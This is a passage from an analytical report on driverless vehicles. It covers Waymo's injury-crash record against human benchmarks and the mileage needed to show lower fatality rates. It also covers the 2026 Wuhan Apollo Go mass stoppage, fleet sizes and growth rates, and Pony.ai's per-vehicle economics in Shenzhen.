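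Some of the detailed results in the IIHS study are based on too few crashes to use. Waymo did 3 percent worse than human drivers in Austin, but Collision Repair Mag noted that this was based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than that of human drivers, based on three crashes. Waymo's newer figures, with 9 cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65, make a real problem with cyclists unlikely.

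The safety comparison is harder to settle in San Francisco because the two studies use very different benchmarks for human drivers there. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS's is 1.27. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles would be 1.33 and 1.69, almost the same as IIHS's 1.33 and 1.73, but its San Francisco benchmark would still be 4.56. The remaining gap probably comes mainly from geography, since IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gave most weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive.

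Waymo's choice seems fairer to its cars, but it strongly affects the result because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the human drivers' injury crashes in the comparison. In the worst case, with IIHS's lower benchmarks applied to Waymo's newest figures in the four cities both studies cover, Waymo would still have had 53 percent fewer injury crashes. The true reduction is probably much larger, because this calculation counts every injury alleged in a Waymo crash but only police-recorded injuries in human drivers' crashes.

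### Insurance claims

Insurance claims data doesn't depend on what people tell the police. It also leaves out many trivial contacts, because people file claims only when they want payment. The studies of Waymo use third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks money from the company for damage or injury, so their results reflect fault more closely than crash counts do.

In 2024 Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared insurance claims over 3.8 million driverless Waymo miles with those against human drivers from the same postal areas. Waymo had 76 percent fewer claims for property damage and none for bodily injury. A later study extended the comparison to 25.3 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain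 Shift* (2026).

The later study also compared Waymo with recent human-driven cars, which have better brakes and warning systems than the average car. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims, so having newer cars explains only a little of its advantage. But Waymo took part in both studies, so they are less independent than the IIHS work.

### Is the comparison fair?

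The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026), which campaigns for safer streets, complained in its headline on the IIHS study that the human bar is "way too low". The complaint is reasonable if a city can choose between robotaxis and sober professional drivers. Waymo replies that its figures measure the effect on roads as they are now, and that nobody can work out the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Even so, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's to do better than Waymo.

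Empty cars are a more technical problem for comparisons with human drivers. A human-driven car always has someone in it who can get hurt, but a robotaxi often travels to its next passenger with nobody aboard. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that among the more severe crashes, 28 percent of those involving a driverless car injured someone, compared with 66 percent of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44 percent when Jang counted only cars with people inside, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Jang's data cover all the American operators, but most of the crashes involved Waymo cars.

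This weakens the injury comparison but doesn't overturn it. Airbags open in an empty Waymo too, and Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag opened is 82 percent below the human rate, the same reduction as for crashes with injuries. An empty car also has no one inside to be hurt, which is a real benefit as long as robotaxis don't add too much traffic. With injury crashes at 18 percent of the human rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of injury crashes rose.

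Waymo also has an interest in the result. It chooses which outcomes to measure and supplies the mileage, and no American rule requires it to publish that mileage. But it must by law report crashes, outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation, and IIHS found a large reduction using its own method. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10 percent, the reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82 to 80 percent.

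### How far must a fleet drive to show that it saves lives?

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's mileage is barely enough to test for a reduction. If fatal crashes happen at random at a steady rate, then

chance of no fatal crash in *n* miles = e^(−rate × *n*)

The chance of driving *n* miles without a fatal crash falls to 5 percent when the rate of fatal crashes per mile multiplied by *n* equals 3. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, its rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence.

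The American traffic death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). To show that it was below that rate, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 273 million miles (439 million km) without a fatal crash. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the required distance to 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates a rate of 1.12 for the first half of the year, which would lower it to 268 million.

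Waymo's 271.3 million miles would therefore have been just short of the 2025 threshold even with no fatal crashes. The company doesn't publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes because it says its mileage is too low for a statistically significant result. Any confirmed fatal crashes in its comparison are among the three crashes in the "serious injury or death" row. If one of them was fatal, the 3 in the formula would rise to 4.7 and the required distance to 431 million miles. If all three were fatal, Waymo would need about 705 million miles.

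The IIHS data provide a closer comparison than the national death rate, which includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. On surface streets in the cities IIHS studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet could show that it beats that rate by driving 136 million miles without a fatal crash. IIHS found no fatal crashes involving Waymo up to the end of 2024, but that is weak evidence that Waymo is safer, because human drivers would have been in only about one over the same 50 million miles.

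A safe fleet can also fail the test through bad luck. If its true death rate were half the national average, it would have 1.5 deaths on average over 273 million miles, and only a 22 percent chance of having none. If it had any, it would need to drive more miles to show that it was safe.

Measuring safety by less severe crashes takes much less time. The table is based on crash rates for human drivers in the US and assumes that each robotaxi drives 300 km a day and has no crash of the given kind.

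| Crash outcome | Distance needed | Time for 100 robotaxis | Time for 1,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to the police | 1.2 million km | 40 days | 4 days |
| Serious injury or death | 23 million km | 2 years | 11 weeks |
| Death | 439 million km | 40 years | 4 years |

Under the fleet reading, 100,000 vehicles would drive 439 million km in about two weeks. If one company had them all, they would provide good evidence about deaths quickly, but only after the cars were already in wide use.

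Some serious crashes also have little to do with how well the robotaxi drove. In June 2026, a speeding SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, hit a Waymo waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver was seriously hurt, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In August, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Such crashes happen to human drivers too, so a fair comparison has to count them for both robotaxis and human drivers, but there are so few deaths that one or two can decide the result.

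### Tesla and the Chinese companies

Tesla has to report its American crashes to NHTSA just as Waymo does, but calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other companies don't provide their driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash. Tesla's robotaxi fleet is also small. Even if all 420 automated vehicles it had registered in Texas at the start of September drove 300 km a day without staff, they would take more than nine years to cover 439 million km. Within days, though, they could drive far enough to measure how often they have ordinary crashes, so Tesla could publish useful evidence now. That evidence would be particularly informative because the cars drive without lidar.

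Baidu has much more experience. By the middle of 2026, its Apollo Go service had driven more than 240 million km with nobody at the wheel, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). That is a little over half of Waymo's distance. In November Baidu gave a total of more than 390 million km, but this includes driving with a safety operator, so it isn't comparable with Waymo's figure.

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, told a business summit in Shenzhen on 17 November that robotaxis are roughly ten times safer than human drivers. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026) does not give the number of crashes, define a crash or describe the human drivers in the comparison. In its quarterly report, Baidu says only that it is "maintaining an excellent safety record."

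The claim could be true, since Waymo's serious-injury rate is about twenty times lower than that of human drivers. It would also be easy to check with the right data. At the American average of one police-recorded crash every 500,000 km, human drivers would have had about 480 crashes over Apollo Go's driverless distance. Cars ten times safer would have had about 48, and Baidu must know roughly how many its cars had. To repeat what IIHS did for Waymo, researchers would need descriptions of each crash, the driverless distance in each city, and police records and traffic counts for human drivers on the same streets.

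No one can say how safe Pony.ai's and WeRide's driverless cars are relative to human drivers without the same kind of comparison. The consultants' test rides described earlier covered far too little distance to provide one. Until outsiders can make that comparison, they can't tell whether the two companies' cars are as safe as Waymo's or much less safe.

DeepRoute.ai's announcements don't include crash counts or distances driven for cars without a driver. The 1.3 billion km the company reported in April came from customers' supervised cars, and it hasn't made clear whether its robotaxis carry safety operators.

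### When many cars stop at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go cars began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, where the company runs its largest driverless service in China. Citing the traffic police, Spooky (2026) writes in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* that the first reports came in at 8:57 pm and that more than 100 cars stopped. Phoenix Tech's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives a figure of 80 to 100 cars, some of them on the city's busy ring roads.

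Some passengers waited in their cars for up to 90 minutes, and one spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before the police came. The help button in that car didn't get the passenger out. According to FintecDaily, another passenger was first told in the car that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. A customer-service agent then answered and blamed the network, and the door opened normally.

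The police said that a system failure was the likely cause and that nobody was hurt. Phoenix Tech reports that the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a safety procedure that stopped them where they were. That would fit what the passenger heard, but Baidu had not published the cause or its remedy by early September. Apollo Go stayed off Wuhan's roads for about four months and returned in August, at first only in some outer districts.

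Phoenix Tech mentions several rear-end collisions that night, which a full crash count should include, but the injury count would be zero. Neither count includes the traffic jams, the frightened passengers or any ambulance that arrived late because a robotaxi blocked its way.

Stopping is usually a sensible response when one car has a fault. Imagine 1,000 robotaxis that each break down for an hour once a year, at unrelated times. About 90% of the time no car would be stuck, and the city would rarely have more than one to clear at once. If all 1,000 depend on the same server, a server failure can stop them all for the same hour. The total time lost is the same, but the city has 1,000 obstacles at once and nowhere near enough staff to move them.

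A problem outside the cars can also affect many of them at once. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in place. FintecDaily quoted an industry source who described this as the same kind of safety procedure as in Wuhan. Human drivers can get through a dark junction, though often slowly, by treating it as a four-way stop or watching one another. A robotaxi that is less able to work out when to go may do no harm by waiting at one junction, but dozens waiting at many junctions make traffic worse just when the city needs clear roads.

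Companies can reduce this risk by designing cars to leave the traffic lane using their own computers if they lose their connection, and by installing new software on a few cars before sending it to the rest. The risk still grows with the size of the fleet. Under the fleet reading, 100,000 vehicles spread over fifty cities would come to 2,000 per city, about twenty times as many as stopped in Wuhan.

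### Does Waymo's record apply to other companies?

Waymo has shown that driverless cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets of several large cities. This record supports Liu's general claim that driving without a human is feasible, although Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, and the company didn't develop them from driver assistance.

Other companies' driverless cars may not be as safe as Waymo's. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, drove in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo and also used lidar. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though each company had driven only about a million miles or less. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which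 hit the pedestrian and then dragged them along the road. Nobody could have predicted that behavior from Waymo's good record at the time. Cruise stopped driverless service that month.

Driverless cars from different companies seem to be good at not running into the vehicle ahead. For each severe rear-end crash in which someone hit a driverless car, Jang found 0.12 in which the driverless car hit someone else. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo the ratio is 0.14, but the sample is small, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. The ratio also doesn't show how often the cars crash overall.

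Even a company's own safety record doesn't automatically carry over to new roads. Waymo had excellent results on city streets but still had trouble with closed lanes on freeways. DeepRoute.ai would likewise need evidence from Shenzhen to show that its cars are safe there, and new evidence for Riyadh.

DeepRoute.ai could begin to show how safe its cars are with less mileage than Waymo has. Suppose it ran 100 robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, they crashed as rarely as Waymo's, and the human crash rate was similar to the one Waymo is compared with. Within about six months, they would very probably have driven far enough to show that they had a lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers. To convince anyone outside the company, DeepRoute.ai would have to publish the crashes, how far the cars drove and which streets they used.

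## How many driverless vehicles are there, and how fast must fleets grow?

The world had roughly 13,000 robotaxis in the autumn of 2026, and probably most ran without a safety operator. If about 10,000 did, that number would have to grow slightly more than twofold every year to reach 100,000 by the end of 2029. The combined fleet of Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide grew at about that pace in 2026, but growth has slowed at Waymo, which has the largest fleet. Driverless delivery vans already outnumber robotaxis by more than two to one.

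### The fleets in late 2026

The table counts vehicles that companies already have, and leaves out orders and plans.

| Operator | Vehicles | Where | Rides per week | Safety operator aboard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 (19 Nov 2026) | 15 US metropolitan areas | 357,000 in California (Sept 2026); about 630,000 in all (estimate) | No |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 (30 Sept 2026) | Beijing, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai; starting elsewhere | At most 480,000 (estimate) | Mostly no |
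| WeRide | Over 2,300 (31 Oct 2026) | Chinese cities, Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Singapore, canton of Zurich | No total given | Not in Guangzhou, Beijing or Abu Dhabi; yes in Singapore |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | No count given; about 1,400 at work (estimate, third quarter of 2026) | 30 cities, including tests | No recent figure | In some cars |
| Tesla | 1,507 registered in Texas (17 Nov 2026) | Austin, Dallas | No figure | In some cars |
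| Zoox (Amazon) | 332 (recall, Dec 2025) | Las Vegas, San Francisco (Dec 2025) | Free rides only (Dec 2025) | No driver's seat |
| DeepRoute.ai | No count given | Three Chinese cities | No figure | Not stated |

Waymo's count comes from its November recalls, which covered every vehicle it had. The number of metropolitan areas comes from Herger (2026), *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. California's ride count is reliable because the state's regulator collects it. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, one and a half times as many as a year earlier.

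Waymo's national total is less certain. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a city-by-city breakdown from Bloomberg that adds up to at least 3,800 cars at the start of September, about 57 percent of them in California. If the cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, Waymo gave about 630,000 rides a week, or 2.7 million a month. Herger's own estimate is 4 million a month, but it assumes 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone. That seems too high, because the total for all of California was 1.53 million, and Los Angeles has more than 900 of the cars.

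Pony.ai's fleet grew by almost 800 cars in the three months to the end of September, from 1,975, according to TMTPost's *小马智行三季报* (2026). Tsui reports that the company averages about 25 rides per vehicle per day. At that rate, the September fleet would provide 480,000 rides a week if every car were in full service, but some probably weren't, since so many had just been added.

WeRide's figures give more reason to doubt that all its cars are busy. Its third-quarter filing, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), reports 21 orders per vehicle per day in China. About 600 of its robotaxis are in the Middle East, so up to 1,700 could be in China. But more than 90 percent of its robotaxi revenue of just over 100 million yuan came from abroad. At 15 yuan a ride and 21 rides a day, the remaining 10 million yuan or so would cover only about 350 cars. WeRide may discount its fares or leave part of them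 to partners, but many of its cars in China may also not be carrying paying passengers yet.

Baidu's fleet is the hardest to count. In November 2025 the company announced more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. Its results a year later, summarised in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), give about 34 million km of automated driving in the quarter but no number of rides or vehicles. If cars in Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, covered the same daily distance as Waymo's in California, about 270 km on average, then about 1,400 were at work. This estimate leaves out idle cars, and Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet did not run for part of the quarter.

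Tesla's registered fleet is growing fastest. It had 420 vehicles on the Texas register in early September, according to 虎嗅网. By 17 November it had 1,507 and Waymo had 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). IT之家 notes that a registered car may not yet be carrying passengers. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) found that the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them. Riders will have missed some, so the number in use is probably between the two.

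Miles driven better indicate how much service Tesla provides. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, but Waymo's drove seven times as many nationally. In early December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't specify whether this included supervised driving.

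Some well-used robotaxis don't count as driverless. Avride, which works with Uber in Dallas, has more than 200 vehicles and has given over 100,000 rides. Koetsier (2026) reports in *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you’ve never heard of* that Avride plans to go fully driverless in 2027.

### Growth since 2024

Early counts of Waymo's fleet also come from recalls. Waymo recalled all 672 of its driverless cars in June 2024, and its December 2025 recall over school buses covered 3,067. Pony.ai reported more than 250 robotaxis in the prospectus for its American share sale in October 2024. WeRide had 1,023 in January 2026, according to its *文远知行与吉利远程深化战略合作，2026年交付2000台前装量产Robotaxi GXR* (2026).

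| Operator | From | To | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 672 (June 2024) | 3,067 (Dec 2025) | 2.8 |
| Waymo | 3,067 (Dec 2025) | 4,488 (Nov 2026) | 1.5 |
| Pony.ai | 250 (Oct 2024) | 2,768 (Sept 2026) | 3.4 |
| WeRide | 1,023 (Jan 2026) | 2,300 (Oct 2026) | 2.9 |

Pony.ai ended 2025 with about 1,160 robotaxis. The three companies' combined fleet therefore nearly doubled, from about 5,250 around the turn of the year to about 9,550 in the autumn.

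Waymo's fleet growth slowed at about the size Pony.ai's fleet has now reached. The Chinese companies may slow down too, since a small fleet can multiply by adding just a few hundred cars but a larger one needs many more. But Waymo has also been replacing its longtime vehicle, the I-PACE, which Jaguar no longer makes, with the Ojai van. In November, Ojais made up only a third of its Texas fleet. If the changeover caused the slowdown, growth could pick up again when Ojai deliveries increase.

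### How much growth does the forecast need?

If a fleet of *N* vehicles grows by a factor *g* each year, then

fleet after three years = *N* × *g*³

Because *g* is cubed, a modest change in the yearly rate makes a large difference by 2029. A fleet of 3,000, slightly larger than Pony.ai's, would reach 24,000 if it doubled every year and 81,000 if it tripled.

| Growth factor per year | 3,000 vehicles become | 10,000 vehicles become |
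|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10,100 | 33,800 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 80,000 |
| 2.5 | 46,900 | 156,000 |
| 3 | 81,000 | 270,000 |

The fleet reading of "at scale" requires 100,000 driverless passenger vehicles worldwide. If 10,000 of today's 13,000 or so robotaxis run without an operator, the number has to grow tenfold, so *g* must be about 2.15. If only 7,000 do, *g* must be about 2.4. The recent combined growth of Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide is just below 2.15, and Waymo's growth over the past year is well below it. If *g* were 1.5, a fleet of 10,000 would grow to about 34,000 by the end of 2029.

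Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, paid for partly with $5 billion of new debt, according to DiMauro (2026) in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. If it did that and then doubled its fleet twice, Waymo alone would have 80,000. But to reach 20,000 it would have to add about 1,150 vehicles a month from now on, and over the past year it added about 120 a month. Stumpf writes in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the plan also reportedly included 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. Waymo had 4,488 in the third week of November, so it will almost certainly miss that target.

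The Chinese companies' targets are smaller. Pony.ai aims for 3,500 robotaxis by the end of 2026, and its plans abroad include more than 2,000 in five European cities and 200 in South Korea by 2028. WeRide expected to pass 2,600 in 2026, an achievable target, and wants tens of thousands by 2030. The ride-hailing company Ruqi, which runs over 600 robotaxis on its platform, hopes to have more than 10,000 in 100 cities within five years, according to Shanghai Securities News's *如祺出行自动驾驶商业化提速* (2026). Some of Ruqi's cars use Pony.ai's system, so adding the two companies' figures would count those cars twice.

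The trip reading, in which robotaxis make a tenth of taxi and ride-hailing trips in China's large cities, is harder to meet. China's transport ministry has recorded about 900 million ride-hailing orders a month in recent years, or 30 million a day. If half of these are in large cities, and ordinary taxis there make the same number of trips, a tenth of the total would be 3 million trips a day. At Pony.ai's 25 rides per vehicle a day, that would take 120,000 robotaxis. Pony.ai, WeRide and Apollo Go probably have about 6,000 operating in China, so *g* would have to be about 2.7.

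Pony.ai and WeRide have both grown faster than that, but one started from a few hundred cars and the other from about a thousand. They would have to keep up the pace until they had tens of thousands, and find passengers for all of them. China will also end 2026 with far fewer than the 14,000 robotaxis Goldman Sachs expected, unless other Chinese companies have several thousand between them.

### Driverless private cars

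Carmakers have announced few private cars that would drive without a human responsible for the driving, and their plans are mostly vague about dates and roads. Tensor, an American start-up, announced one in August 2025 and promised the first deliveries in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates from the second half of 2026. In October 2025 the electric-car maker Lucid said it would work with NVIDIA to build a Level 4 car for private buyers, but gave no firm date. Toyota and Waymo agreed in April 2025 to explore putting Waymo's technology into private cars, but gave no date or list of roads.

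General Motors plans to sell a Cadillac in 2028 that lets the driver look away from the road on highways. But the driver would still have to take over on request, so the car would be Level 3 and wouldn't count as driverless. Huawei expects large-scale sales in 2027, but those would also be of Level 3 cars.

Tesla is inviting individuals and companies to register their interest in buying a Cybercab. According to 虎嗅网, staff at a Tesla showroom in Beijing said Tesla would maintain and run the car as a robotaxi and share the income with its owner. Tesla hasn't published final terms. An owner on these terms would be investing in a robotaxi fleet and would still need other transport.

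None of these announcements comes close to driverless sales of hundreds of thousands a year by 2029. A carmaker could still reach that level, but it would have to settle on the backup brakes, steering and computers soon. The forecast therefore looks much less likely to come true for private cars than for fleets.

### What limits the growth?

#### Factories

Going from 10,000 vehicles to 100,000 would mean adding about 12,000 in 2027, 25,000 in 2028 and 54,000 in 2029, plus replacements for worn-out cars. These are small numbers for an industry that builds tens of millions of cars a year. WeRide and its manufacturing partner Farizon, part of Geely, expect to finish a robotaxi in under every ten minutes, instead of one every hour. Running two eight-hour shifts 250 days a year, such a line could build about 24,000 vehicles annually, compared with 4,000 at the old pace.

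Tesla has even larger plans. It is spending €3 billion on its plant near Berlin, and IT之家 reports that new facilities there could make up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. Factories take time to reach full output, so these facilities can't add many cars before Liu's deadline. But the plan suggests that companies with a working driverless system and enough customers could get the cars.

#### Depots and charging

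Robotaxis need places to charge and people to clean and repair them. A car that uses 50 kilowatt-hours a day would need two hours on a 25-kilowatt wireless charger, which the Cybercab supports. If each charger were busy half the time, it could serve six cars a day. A city with 2,000 robotaxis would need about 330 chargers, which would draw a little over 8 megawatts when all were in use. Operators can build this, but they have to find land near their passengers because cars earn no fares while driving to a distant depot.

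Automation reduces maintenance work. Pony.ai's cars can find their own charging spaces, and the company says one worker can charge, clean and check dozens of cars in an hour. But Ruqi still plans 1,000 maintenance networks for its roughly 10,000 vehicles.

The number of remote staff has to grow as well. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, Hubbard reports. At that rate, 100,000 robotaxis driving 300 km a day would need help about 90,000 times a day. Waymo could lower the rate by making its software more independent, but the rate was the same as in the previous quarter.

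#### New cities

A company can't simply send 10,000 cars to the first city that admits them. Waymo had about 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, its largest market, in September. If that were the limit for a city, 100,000 robotaxis would need more than 80 cities with fleets that size. About two thirds of Waymo's fleet was in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, while Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio had only dozens of cars each.

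Companies that already have a service can extend it quickly. In October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is about a sixth of the area it served in September. In Guangzhou, Pony.ai has joined separate districts into one area of more than 1,000 square kilometres, so its cars can take longer trips across the city.

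Starting in a new city takes longer. Pony.ai told 定焦One that its driving system adapts to new markets faster than it used to, but that the company has to apply again for permits and adjust to local road rules, signs, fares and habits. Governments can also stop expansion everywhere at once. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months after the Wuhan breakdown.

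Local partners make expansion easier. Outside China, WeRide provides the technology and remote support while partners pay for the cars and run most of the service. Its Middle Eastern fleet grew from about 400 vehicles to 600 in three months. DeepRoute.ai could use the same arrangement with the carmakers it already supplies, so it would need much less money and staff.

#### Passengers

Waymo's latest California figures show that a fleet can grow faster than its ridership. Its cars drove 18 percent more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent.

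Hubbard offers three possible explanations. Waymo may have more cars than it has customers for, it may be sending empty cars into areas it plans to open, or it may have distributed its fleet poorly while freeway service was returning. Waymo stayed off freeways for more than two months until late July, and ridership recovered strongly in September. Its second withdrawal from freeways, in November, could therefore set ridership back again.

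This matters more if "at scale" means a share of trips than if it means a number of vehicles. A company can reach a vehicle target with underused cars, at least while investors are willing to pay for them, but it can't carry a tenth of a city's trips that way.

### Do delivery vans already fulfil the forecast?

Ang reports that Neolix has more than 32,000 Level 4 delivery vans and permits in over 300 Chinese cities and regions. It had about 27,000 vans in September. Its fleet is about two and a half times as large as those of all the robotaxi companies combined.

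Ang paraphrases Liu as saying that autonomous vehicles "will operate at large scale without drivers within three years". Liu was talking about robotaxis and the cars that DeepRoute.ai's customers sell, so Neolix's vans don't fulfill the forecast, even though tens of thousands of them were already driving without a human aboard when Liu spoke.

Moving parcels is also much easier than moving people. A van has no passenger who can be hurt by hard braking or trapped inside when it stops. With no one on board, it can wait ten minutes for a gap in traffic or take a longer route to avoid a difficult junction. Driving slowly also makes it much easier to stop in time.

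Delivery companies also have more control over where their vehicles go. An operator can check a van's route in advance and repeat it every day, whereas a robotaxi has to take passengers anywhere they want within its operating area. In Shenzhen, 837 driverless delivery vans worked on 2,890 routes at the end of July (张, 2026, *le déploiement des véhicules autonomes de livraison passe à la vitesse supérieure*). Vans can also work at night, when the streets are quieter and close to half of Neolix's orders arrive.

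The vans face some difficulties that robotaxis don't, such as crowded fish markets. They also show that the practical limits on growth can be overcome. Neolix has obtained permission in hundreds of places, found enough customers and built a maintenance operation with about one person for every 50 vans. Nearly 2,000 of its vans form a single network in Qingdao, as many as each of fifty cities would have under the fleet reading.

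Yu Enyuan, Neolix's chief executive, told 定焦One that the company concentrated on driving technology when it had hundreds or a few thousand vans, but that charging, repairs and safety management took up much more of its effort once it had tens of thousands. Yu added that new safety problems appear when a city has more than a thousand vans running around the clock. Robotaxi companies are only now reaching that size in individual cities, and they will have to deal with such problems at higher speeds and with passengers on board.

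## Can driverless services pay for themselves?

Pony.ai's robotaxis in Shenzhen earn roughly what they cost to buy and run, yet the company made an operating loss of $68.7 million in the third quarter of 2026. The per-car figures exclude the cost of the engineers who write the driving software, and low Chinese fares leave little to pay them with. Liu told the audience in Macau that scale depends on a "low-cost but safety-guaranteed solution". The vehicles are now cheap enough, but the cost of the service also includes this engineering work.

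### What the vehicle costs

A production car converted into a robotaxi could once cost more than a million yuan, about $150,000 at the autumn 2026 rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Gasgoo and 虎嗅网 report that the latest models cost much less.

| Vehicle | Design | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, 2027 model | Adapted production car | Under 230,000 yuan ($34,000), a target |
| WeRide GXR | Adapted production van | About $40,000 |
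| Apollo Go RT6 | Purpose-built | Just over 200,000 yuan ($30,000) |
| Tesla Cybercab | Purpose-built | Under $30,000 to manufacture |

These are the companies' own figures, and they may not all cover the same things. Waymo doesn't publish the cost of its current vehicles. In 2021 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, compared the cost of a fully equipped Waymo to that of a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which would put it well over $100,000.

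Most of the savings came from parts that ordinary cars now use too. Pony.ai told 定焦One that its seventh-generation driving kit costs 70 percent less than the one before, with the computer down 80 percent and the lidar down 68 percent. According to Gasgoo, the average price of RoboSense's lidar for driver assistance fell from about 2,600 yuan in 2024 to 1,800 in 2025. If a car lasts five years, ten units at that price would add about 10 yuan a day to its cost, so a robotaxi company now saves little by leaving lidar out.

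DeepRoute.ai plans to adapt production cars, as Pony.ai does. A purpose-built vehicle can leave out the parts that only a driver needs, and the small Cybercab also needs only a battery of under 50 kilowatt-hours. But its maker must first pay for a new platform and production line. Suppose these cost 3 billion yuan and save 30,000 yuan a vehicle, roughly the gap between the RT6 and Pony.ai's 2027 target. The maker would then have to build 100,000 vehicles to break even. DeepRoute.ai's choice therefore makes sense for a company with a small fleet, provided its carmaker customers can add the backup brakes and steering cheaply.

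### One car's accounts in Shenzhen

The best-known figure for a Chinese robotaxi's earnings is 394 yuan a day. Pony.ai's results, *PONY AI Inc. Scales with 160% Robotaxi Revenues Growth YoY* (2026), describe it as net revenue per vehicle on a record day, 22 March 2026, though iChongqing called it average net income. The cars averaged 25 orders that day, or about 16 yuan a ride. Pony.ai still had to pay running costs out of that revenue.

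The average for February is a better guide. Pony.ai announced in *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen* that each car took in 338 yuan a day from 23 orders, enough to break even. The month included the Chinese New Year holiday, when the cars averaged 26 orders a day, so ordinary days were probably a little below the month's average. By September, the average had risen to about 25 rides a day per car.

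Pony.ai counts the depreciation of the car and its driving kit, charging, maintenance, remote staff, insurance, labour, parking and network costs. If the cars just broke even, these costs came to about 338 yuan a day. The company doesn't publish the individual amounts, so the breakdown below is an estimate.

| Cost | Yuan a day | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Car and driving kit | 126 | 230,000 yuan spread over five years |
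| Remote assistance | 60 | Three shifts at 400 yuan each, shared by 20 cars |
| Charging | 45 | 50 kilowatt-hours at 0.9 yuan |
| Insurance | 25 | Half of a taxi premium of 18,000 yuan a year |
| Cleaning, repair, ground staff, parking, network | 82 | The remainder |
| **Total** | **338** | |

Five years is a plausible working life. Pony.ai designed its new light truck to last 600,000 km, and a robotaxi driving 300 km a day would cover that distance in five and a half years. The cars on the road in February probably cost more than the 2027 target. If so, the car's share was larger and the other items were smaller.

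According to Pony.ai's third-quarter filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the insurance premium per car fell by 19 percent at renewal, from about half of a human-driven taxi's in 2025 to about 40 percent. Insurers lose money if they set premiums too low, so the lower premium is some evidence that the cars cause few expensive crashes, though a discount can also reflect hard bargaining. On the assumptions above, the cut saves only about 5 yuan per car a day.

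### How long does a car take to earn back its price?

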